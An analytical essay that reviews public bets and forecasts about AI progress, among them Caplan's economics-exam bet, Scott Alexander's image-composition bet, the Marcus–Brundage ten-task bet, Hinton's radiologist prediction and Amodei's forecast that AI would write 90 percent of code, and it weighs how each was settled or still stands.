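GPT-4 came out two months after the bet. Barnett gave it the exam and awarded it 66 points, when 60 was enough for an A. Caplan graded a separate run and gave it 73, the equivalent of the fourth-best score in his class. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me" and that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

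Caplan's first explanation was that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post, which included the answers. Friends who knew the technology told him it had not, and he tested this by giving GPT-4 a new exam from a different course. It scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A (Caplan, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). This largely rules out memorisation, though two exams are fewer than the six the bet requires.

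After the first A, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent but did not concede. In early 2025, Manifold still listed the bet as undecided and put his chance at 7 percent. Unless Caplan concedes, Barnett has until 2029 to choose the model and call for the six exams, so delay can only help Barnett.

### Why the sceptics lost, and the bets that sceptics win

Barnett in 2022 and Caplan in 2023 both relied heavily on the poor performance of AI systems at the time. They treated a 6.9 percent score or a D as a measure of how hard the task was for AI, when it only showed how a model performed on one day. Caplan also made a general argument about new technologies, but it would have applied equally to any model and did not account for how quickly language models had improved.

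Christiano fits this pattern only partly. He doubted that language models would manage the hard combinatorics problems, but he had already raised his probability considerably after looking at olympiad questions. He later said that his final figure was lower because he tended to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in his own field and wanted to stay consistent. But he did not think this was the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In other words, he had thought slower progress about 90 percent likely. A forecaster can reason well and still be unlucky in that way, so his loss is weaker evidence of a mistake than Barnett's.

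People have sometimes won by betting against fast AI progress, though these three cases could suggest otherwise. David Levy won two chess bets by expecting slow progress, and Barnett would probably have won money on the two physical milestones on his list if he had bet on them separately. One commenter who worked with robots predicted in 2022 that the dishwasher milestone would not be met even by 2030, because of hardware limits as well as speed. He was right at least up to the first deadline. He also predicted that AI would not pass 90 percent on MATH or win an olympiad gold by 2030.

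The terms helped the sceptics on both physical milestones. A robot counted only if it had a public demonstration with published error rates, and Tesla had to publish figures that included every mistake a human driver had prevented. A company could have met the standard without publishing the proof. But neither milestone seems to have failed only for lack of published proof, and Barnett remained confident about the robot in his otherwise harsh review.

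Optimists have failed more often in public predictions without stakes. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent forecasts, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The other four all overestimated the speed of AI. They included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and people who predict that little will happen rarely make headlines.

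Settled bets have the opposite bias. When two people bet on whether AI will do something by a given date, the one who expects fast progress can win at any time, while the other normally has to wait for the deadline. At any given moment, the settled bets will therefore include too many wins for fast progress. Caplan has another bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky can win $5,000 as soon as one sufficiently dramatic year occurs, but Caplan cannot win until the end of 2044.

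## Bets that turn on wording: image generators and the Marcus–Brundage tasks

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet on AI that depended on what people saw in a picture, and it took three years and several rounds of argument to settle. An olympiad gold medal is easier to recognise because the contest awards it by points.

### Five pictures and a three-year deadline

Soon after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. It drew most of the shapes and colours but mixed up which went where. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts in specified relations. Alexander expected ordinary research to fix the problem within months. A reader named Vitor thought that truly fixing it was "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level intelligence, because a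 model would need some internal picture of the world.

They bet $100 on five scenes, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
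- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

On June 1, 2025, Alexander could choose the best available model, which would draw each scene ten times. He would win if, for three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander later described this as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the pass mark was much lower than mastery. If a model gets any given scene right only one time in ten, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 percent. Its chance of managing that for three or more of the five scenes, which would have won him the bet, is 77 percent.

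### A victory claimed too early

In September 2022 Alexander declared that he had already won. According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Google's Imagen got three scenes right: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right and a third on the eleventh picture, one past the limit.

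Readers objected that Imagen's pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had his staff judge the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with newer models, and the best, DALL-E 3, passed on two scenes. Even the cat scene had needed a ruling, because the prompt does not make clear who is wearing the top hat. Surge AI's evaluators agreed that it most likely belonged on the cat. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people had forecast whether Chen would judge that an image model had won the bet in 2023, and *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows their combined estimate at 90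 percent. They had to predict both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be, and they would have been right if DALL-E 3 had produced one acceptable picture of a third scene.

Google's Imagen 3 probably passed in late 2024. Alexander credited it with three of the five scenes, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, credited it with four. But Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and counted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by luck.

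### What the win says about scaling

Alexander wanted the bet to bear on whether AI could achieve compositionality without a fundamentally new approach. In 2022 he had taken Imagen's pictures as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" could produce it. Surge AI described the dispute similarly, saying that Alexander expected bigger models of much the same kind to fix compositional errors, while the critic Gary Marcus thought AI needed fundamentally new approaches.

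In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but called it a stupid bet, because developers can train a model on any public prompts. Within a few minutes, he found scenes that GPT-4o could not draw. One was a row of five figures, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, which the model got wrong four times running.

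Memorised prompts cannot be the whole explanation, though. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. One of Alexander's readers changed the colours and shapes in an old example about stacked blocks, and the model got that right too. But when Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, GPT-4o could not get everything right. These are only a handful of examples, but they suggest a real skill that broke down as the prompts became more detailed.

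Marcus also replied that Alexander had addressed the wrong claim. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (made-up facts) and reasoning, and that this still seemed true.

The bet is a poor test of that claim. Its terms allowed any model built in any way, and GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size, because OpenAI had built image generation into its language model instead of using a separate system. Testing pure scaling would require comparing models of the same design trained on different amounts of data. The bet was also made by Vitor, not Marcus. The result counts against Vitor's view, because a model nowhere near human-level intelligence drew the scenes he had thought would be so hard.

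However, Marcus's claim in this form is not much use for predicting what AI will be able to do, because companies change the data, size and design of their models together. Someone could be right that data alone would never be enough and still be badly wrong about what image generators would draw in 2025.

The examples also went out of date. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's new Imagen 4 had failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle, in a picture Willison shared. The model also added a road sign that the prompt hadn't requested.

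### Ten tasks at ten to one

Marcus made his own bet on December 30, 2024, against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. They wanted to bet on general ability, so they chose tasks much broader than generating five pictures. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks. The second column gives an assessment of where each stands in December 2026.

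| Task | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions without making anything up | In dispute |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | In dispute, probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no obvious inventions | In dispute |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | In dispute, probably close |
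| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | In dispute |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert | In dispute |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | In dispute |
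| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Met |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and it has broad discretion and can take months if necessary. Using a completely separate system for each task would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

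Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus's is about 9 percent. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence. The warning is fair, because someone certain of winning would also accept 10 to 1.

The inference about Brundage is also weaker because, according to a footnote, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. Brundage can therefore lose only the choice of charity. If he would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, and thinks a dollar to Marcus's choice does half as much good, his break-even probability falls to about 82 percent, which is still high but lower than the headline odds imply.

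In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. If that estimate was right, Brundage should have expected to lose about $16,000 at face value.

### Why seven successes would not be enough

On related questions, those Metaculus forecasters gave a 99 percent chance that AI would be able to answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it would be able to convert proofs. They could still favour Marcus because Brundage loses if AI fails at any three of the ten tasks, and three of them require books, screenplays and discoveries good enough to win the world's most famous prizes. One reader commented that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

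As an invented example, suppose the three prize tasks each have a 50 percent chance of success, the other seven each have a 95 percent chance, and all ten are independent. The expected number of successes is 8.15, but the chance of at least eight is only 74 percent. Someone with these estimates should therefore refuse Brundage's side at the bet's odds, despite expecting more than eight successes. Raising the prize tasks to 70 percent each brings the chance of winning to 90 percent, still slightly too low to justify taking the bet.

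The rule also discards most of the information about progress. If AI does seven tasks superbly, Brundage loses just as he would if AI had stopped improving in 2024. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could count toward two tasks at most.

### The tasks in late 2026

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive but said he knew of no AI that had succeeded on any of the ten.

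However, the bet depends on what is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so a lack of public successes does not decide it. The judges are not supposed to fail a task merely because nobody has tried it.

Converting proofs is the clearest success. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof produced by a stronger internal model. Claude's vast Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that length is no longer an obstacle. The bet's task is easier in one respect, because Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rest entirely or nearly entirely on existing formal libraries after Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording. But they require success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that converts 97 percent of papers correctly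 would pass that test only 54 percent of the time, so a strict judge could still want the test to be run.

There is also a good case that AI can pass the novel-reading task. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post that scores past forecasts, judged that AI could "perhaps" pass it by the end of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The film task is harder to judge. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2025 that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video. Another replied that a fair test would need an unpublished script, because a model may have read thousands of fan explanations of a famous show. Neither comment helps much in judging whether a model knows when to laugh, which the task also requires.

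For video games, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and AGI Society reports that it did so on 96 percent of levels. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure. That figure seems fairer for the bet, since the terms permit some tailoring and a person may remember the last move. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are puzzles built for a benchmark, and the bet covers "almost any new video game", which includes fast three-dimensional games not designed to test AI.

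Three more tasks depend on how many mistakes the judges will tolerate. According to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which draws on independent evaluations, Astra hallucinates significantly less than its predecessor. That helps with obituaries and legal briefs, but Astra still hallucinates sometimes, and the terms do not give an acceptable rate. *The New York Times* also prints corrections to its obituaries. For code, the best score on the index of coding agents in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was 70, which is well short of "reliably" and "bug-free" on a literal reading. But human teams rarely ship 10,000 lines without a bug either, so judges who hold AI to a professional's standard could reach a different answer.

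The most interesting dispute is over scientific discovery. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), Astra answers 98 percent of 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems at under $3 each. The problems would take a world expert about a day or less, and other people had already thought of the questions, so the result shows great skill but no discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 are a better argument that AI has made one. The Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough, if the judges count mathematics as science (there is no Nobel Prize for it). But a mathematician guided Claude for months, which is hard to describe as "little or no human involvement", and the judges would also have to decide whether proving something most experts already believed shifts a paradigm.

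Marcus has a strong case on the remaining tasks, the books and screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered a related test in which AI must make an original text adventure or visual novel, at least as good as an admired human one, from a single paragraph of instructions. It found that AI had pretty clearly not done this yet.

A strict judge might therefore count one task out of ten in December 2026, and a very generous one might count eight, the number Brundage needs. If AI still can't do the two literary tasks, he needs all eight of the others to count, including the one about discovery.

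Marcus had also forecast, with an earlier deadline, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* scores this as correct. It was a safe forecast, since any number from zero to four would have made it correct, and it is compatible with fast progress afterwards. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI had reliably solved none of them, which was closer to his real view and much closer to what happened.

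### The offers Elon Musk ignored

Some of the ten tasks come from a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, after Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake and others raised the pool to $500,000 within hours. To count as AGI, AI had to manage at least three of five tasks: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting proofs.

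Musk never answered. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet after each of two later predictions, and Musk did not reply to those offers either. One prediction was that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The other, from August 2026, was that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said. But half a million dollars means almost nothing to one of the richest people in the world, and accepting would have given a critic years of publicity. Suppose, as a guess, that Musk had a 95 percent chance of ignoring the offer if he believed his forecast and a 98 percent chance if he did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97, so his silence should barely change anyone's opinion of his sincerity. The failure of his forecast for 2025 is much better evidence about whether to trust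 his dates.

It may even have been a good bet for him. Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which is essentially the condition in the 2022 offer. AI has since completed the proof task and probably the novel task, and there are three years left for a third.

The two lists also show how much the choice of tasks matters. In 2022 Marcus wanted AI to do three of five tasks before anyone could speak of AGI. By the end of 2024, he and Brundage had dropped the cooking task to avoid a bet on robots, added the three prize tasks and asked for eight out of ten. The additions came from Marcus's proposals for testing whether AI could match leading humans, which is a reasonable but different question. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, even though both are meant to show whether AI has become general.

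### Precise terms and loose ones

Alexander and Vitor wrote down the exact prompts, the number of tries and the date, but they still ended up arguing about the colour of a basketball. Resolving the bet brought Alexander and Marcus no closer to agreement. Surge AI's evaluators had asked in 2024 how well it measured image understanding. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks closer to what they disagree about, but those tasks depend on words such as "engaging", "cogent" and "Pulitzer-caliber", which the panel must interpret.

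Loosely defined terms are still better than undefined ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither defined the term. AGI Society included the Marcus–Brundage tasks among the tests it compared with Astra's results. People who disagree about the ten tasks can at least argue about a particular obituary or program.

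Bettors can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on what would demonstrate a skill, without publishing the questions. The First Proof mathematicians similarly withheld their own proofs until the models had answered. Bettors can also state a success rate instead of writing "reliably", and have the judge rule on a few borderline examples before any money is at stake.

In his new offer to Alexander, Marcus predicted that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find scenes that AI draws wrongly. He can hardly lose, because he can keep making a scene harder, for instance by adding heads to a bear, until the model makes a mistake. In a fairer version, a third party would write descriptions of 100 new scenes after the model's release, each with an agreed number of objects and relations, and give them to both the model and human illustrators. Marcus would win if the model made clearly more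 mistakes than the illustrators.

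## Predictions about jobs and code by Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei

Most famous predictions about AI have no stakes and no agreed terms for judging them, so people can argue for years about what the expert predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made one about radiologists, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one about computer code. Critics list both as failures, although each man was at least partly right about what AI would be able to do.

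### Hinton's two claims

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", referring to the doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms and other scans. Data Skeptic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists in five years, then adding that "it might be ten years". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

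The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that he found the argument compelling and that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on AI image reading, but he knew much less about what radiologists do all day, what the law allows and how many scans patients will want, and his advice also depended on those. The ten years Hinton had allowed for his prediction ended in the autumn of 2026.

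### Does AI read scans better?

AI caught up with radiologists early on narrow tasks. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2017 model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such tools can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from other hospitals. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

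Promising early results had misled people before. By 2010, US clinics were using an older kind of detection software on about 74 percent of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

A randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden gives much better evidence for modern AI (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

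Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Another 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that screening missed and that was found before the next round. Screening with AI therefore caught 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 percent, of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

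The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, so AI good enough to improve screening existed at about the time Hinton had predicted. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI alone would have done better. Regulators have only just begun to allow AI to report on mammograms without a radiologist. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a product from the company Vara that received European certification in September 2026 to do this for normal mammograms.

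Approvals are weaker evidence than trials. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,039 AI devices for radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. Most products are designed to detect a single condition in one type of image, and the maker of a tool that assists a doctor only has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 FDA-authorised AI devices across all fields of medicine to registered prospective trials.

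General-purpose models started far behind radiologists and are improving quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a test of 50 difficult cases on which radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. The test's 2026 successor had 200 cases and also scored confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, an equally confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the highest-scoring model 758, although the most accurate model got nearly as many cases right as the radiologists.

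This rule heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Each case is worth 10 points, so a reader who answers all 200 with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A reader who gets the same 120 right but admits to not knowing the other 80 scores 1,200. That seems a sensible way to score a doctor's assistant, but accuracy alone is closer to what Hinton predicted, and on that measure the gap had nearly closed.

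Hinton's claim about images was therefore too early for a five-year deadline but partly right for a ten-year one. AI matches or beats radiologists on some specific tasks, and radiologists can do better with AI than without it. Nobody has shown that AI alone is better than radiologists across the whole range of scans.

### Why hospitals still want radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists was bad. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States grew 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. In 2025, hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and that there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. That is roughly one posting for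 every five radiologists, though a single vacancy can produce several postings.

These numbers don't show that AI created the demand. Americans have been getting older and more of them have health insurance, so hospitals would probably have needed more radiologists anyway. Some of the evidence people cite is about radiologic technologists, who take the images that radiologists interpret. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points out that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 technologists short, but hospitals would still need technologists to position patients even if AI read every scan perfectly.

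Law and insurance would protect radiologists' jobs for a while even if software read scans perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Katz has budgets to manage, but if he is even partly right, the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how well AI reads scans. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the workforce grew, which settles his claim about jobs but not his claim about how well AI would read images.

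Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study which found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading and the other work still grew in proportion to the number of scans, each scan would need 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time as it does now. Hospitals would then need about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64) to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

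An increase of that size has happened before. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists could read scans much faster. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per insured American rose 60 percent, and doctors began ordering whole-body scans for patients who would not have had one before.

The calculation depends heavily on the 36 percent figure, though. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. For someone who spends 80 percent of the day reading, the number of scans would have to rise fivefold. AI may also save less reading time than the calculation assumes. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to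 check every finding and decide which are false.

### How Hinton explained the mistake

Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to the summary in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He is being a little generous to himself, because someone who meant only image analysis would have had no reason to tell medical schools to stop training radiologists.

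Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), saying he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his picture of the profession on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a job in which he only interpreted scans. He also said he had overlooked how much demand would grow once scans became cheaper to read. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

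Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has estimated he was off by about a factor of three. If that factor applies to his original five-year prediction, AI should be reading most scans by about 2031.

### Amodei and "90 percent of the code"

On March 10, 2025, Amodei answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code".

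Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast that week as "90% of all the code produced", which is a natural way to understand "the world" but goes further than his words. The article also said that the predicted change could eliminate thousands of jobs. In the same answer as the forecast, Amodei had said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as those tasks remained, though he thought it would eventually take them over too.

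The six months ended in September 2025. Nobody measures AI's share of all code, but the figures that large companies gave that spring were far below 90 percent. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share at perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories. Google's Sundar Pichai said that well over 30 percent of its new code involved suggestions from AI. Both companies build AI tools themselves, yet even if their shares had doubled by September, they would have been well below 90 percent.

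In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. A year later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing is better evidence than a remark on stage, because misleading investors can have legal consequences. However, it does not show when the share first passed 90 percent.

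Whether Amodei was right depends on the denominator, meaning the total of which AI was supposed to write 90 percent:

| What "the code" means | Evidence | Verdict on the six-month forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All code, everywhere | 20 to 30 percent or somewhat more at Microsoft and Google in April 2025 | Clear miss |
| Code at Anthropic and some companies it works with | Amodei's statement in October 2025 | Hit, or about a month late, if he was right |
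| All of Anthropic's code contributions | Over 90 percent in September 2026, according to its filing | Achieved within 18 months, exact date unknown |

AI can write 90 percent of the code at a few companies with almost no effect on its share worldwide. If those companies produce 1 percent of all code and AI's share everywhere else is 30 percent, the overall share is 30.6 percent. The first row is the fairest reading of Amodei's forecast, since he spoke of "the world" and was answering a question about employment in general. The forecast had not come true by its deadline, but it described the leading company fairly well.

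### Share of code and share of work

*2025 in AI predictions* also scores the forecast as false, but partly because it considers the number of lines an irrelevant metric. That reason seems wrong, because Amodei predicted who would write the code. Counting lines is a fair way to score that forecast, even though the count is a poor measure of how much of an engineer's job AI has taken over.

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a week by hand. She then starts using an agent that adds 900 lines of tests, small tools and experiments she wouldn't have bothered to write. AI now writes 90 percent of her code, but she still writes 100 lines by hand and also has to review the other 900.

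Even if AI replaces code that a programmer would have written herself, coding is only part of her job. If it takes up 30 percent of her time and AI does nine tenths of it, she saves at most 27 percent of her time, minus the time she spends checking the code. Months after saying that AI was writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, Amodei estimated the speedup at 15 to 20 percent.

### Commercial interest and Elon Musk's dates

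Anthropic sells a coding tool, so a forecast that AI will soon write nearly all code also promotes its product. Amodei also had an honest reason to expect fast progress, since he could see unreleased models and how his own engineers used them. But Anthropic was very unrepresentative, because its engineers build the tool, know its weaknesses and are strongly encouraged to use it. Commercial interest probably matters most in the choice of evidence, since Amodei could defend his forecast without saying anything false by talking about the companies where it had been most accurate.

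The size of an expert's financial interest does not predict their error very well. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* notes that Hinton was an emeritus professor who also worked for Google. He had little to gain from a shortage of radiologists, yet his forecast was off by years.

Interests can also lead executives to play down the effects of AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, now says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused reading scans with the whole job. He is right, but a chip company benefits if the public is less afraid of AI. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. More recently he has argued that it may also expand some kinds of work.

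Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little", while most other groups had expected too little. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expect within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits this rule if "the code" means Anthropic's code, because the month given in the filing, September 2026, was 18 months after he spoke. But the rule allows an event to take three times as long as predicted, and Hinton says he was wrong by the same factor. A year's delay hardly matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for AI coding tools, whereas a medical student would be greatly affected if five years became fifteen.

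Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has been much less reliable. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In November 2025, weeks before that deadline, the best general-purpose model scored no more than 57 percent on the original radiology test, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Radiologists scored 83 percent. Musk could reply that a machine may be smarter overall and still be bad at reading scans, but he never defined "smarter".

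In 2025 he predicted "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", for that year or "next year for sure", so he has until the end of 2026. Models have since surpassed nearly everyone at proving theorems, but the radiologists still beat all 16 models on the newer test's main score, and one such exception is enough to make the forecast false. His August 2026 forecast about digital work has another year to run. The 2024 forecast was for "next year", so Todd's rule is very lenient in postponing the verdict on it until 2027 at the earliest.

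### When jobs follow capability

Musk was wrong about what AI could do, whereas Hinton's main mistake was to assume that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists once software could read scans. Amodei avoided the simplest version of this mistake by saying that programmers would still have plenty to do, but he expected the rest of the world to adopt AI coding about as fast as his own company.

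Adoption times vary widely. Within 18 months of Amodei's forecast, Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code. In radiology, almost ten years passed after Hinton's statement before Vara received permission to report normal mammograms by itself in Europe. Hospitals can't change their tools as quickly as software companies because they have to deal with regulators and insurers, and a mistake could kill a patient.

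Radiology is therefore less reassuring for other professions than Gans suggests. He argues that radiologists were like the canary in a coal mine, and that their survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But the rule that a licensed physician must do the final reading protects radiologists, and one of Mousa's readers pointed out that software developers have no equivalent.

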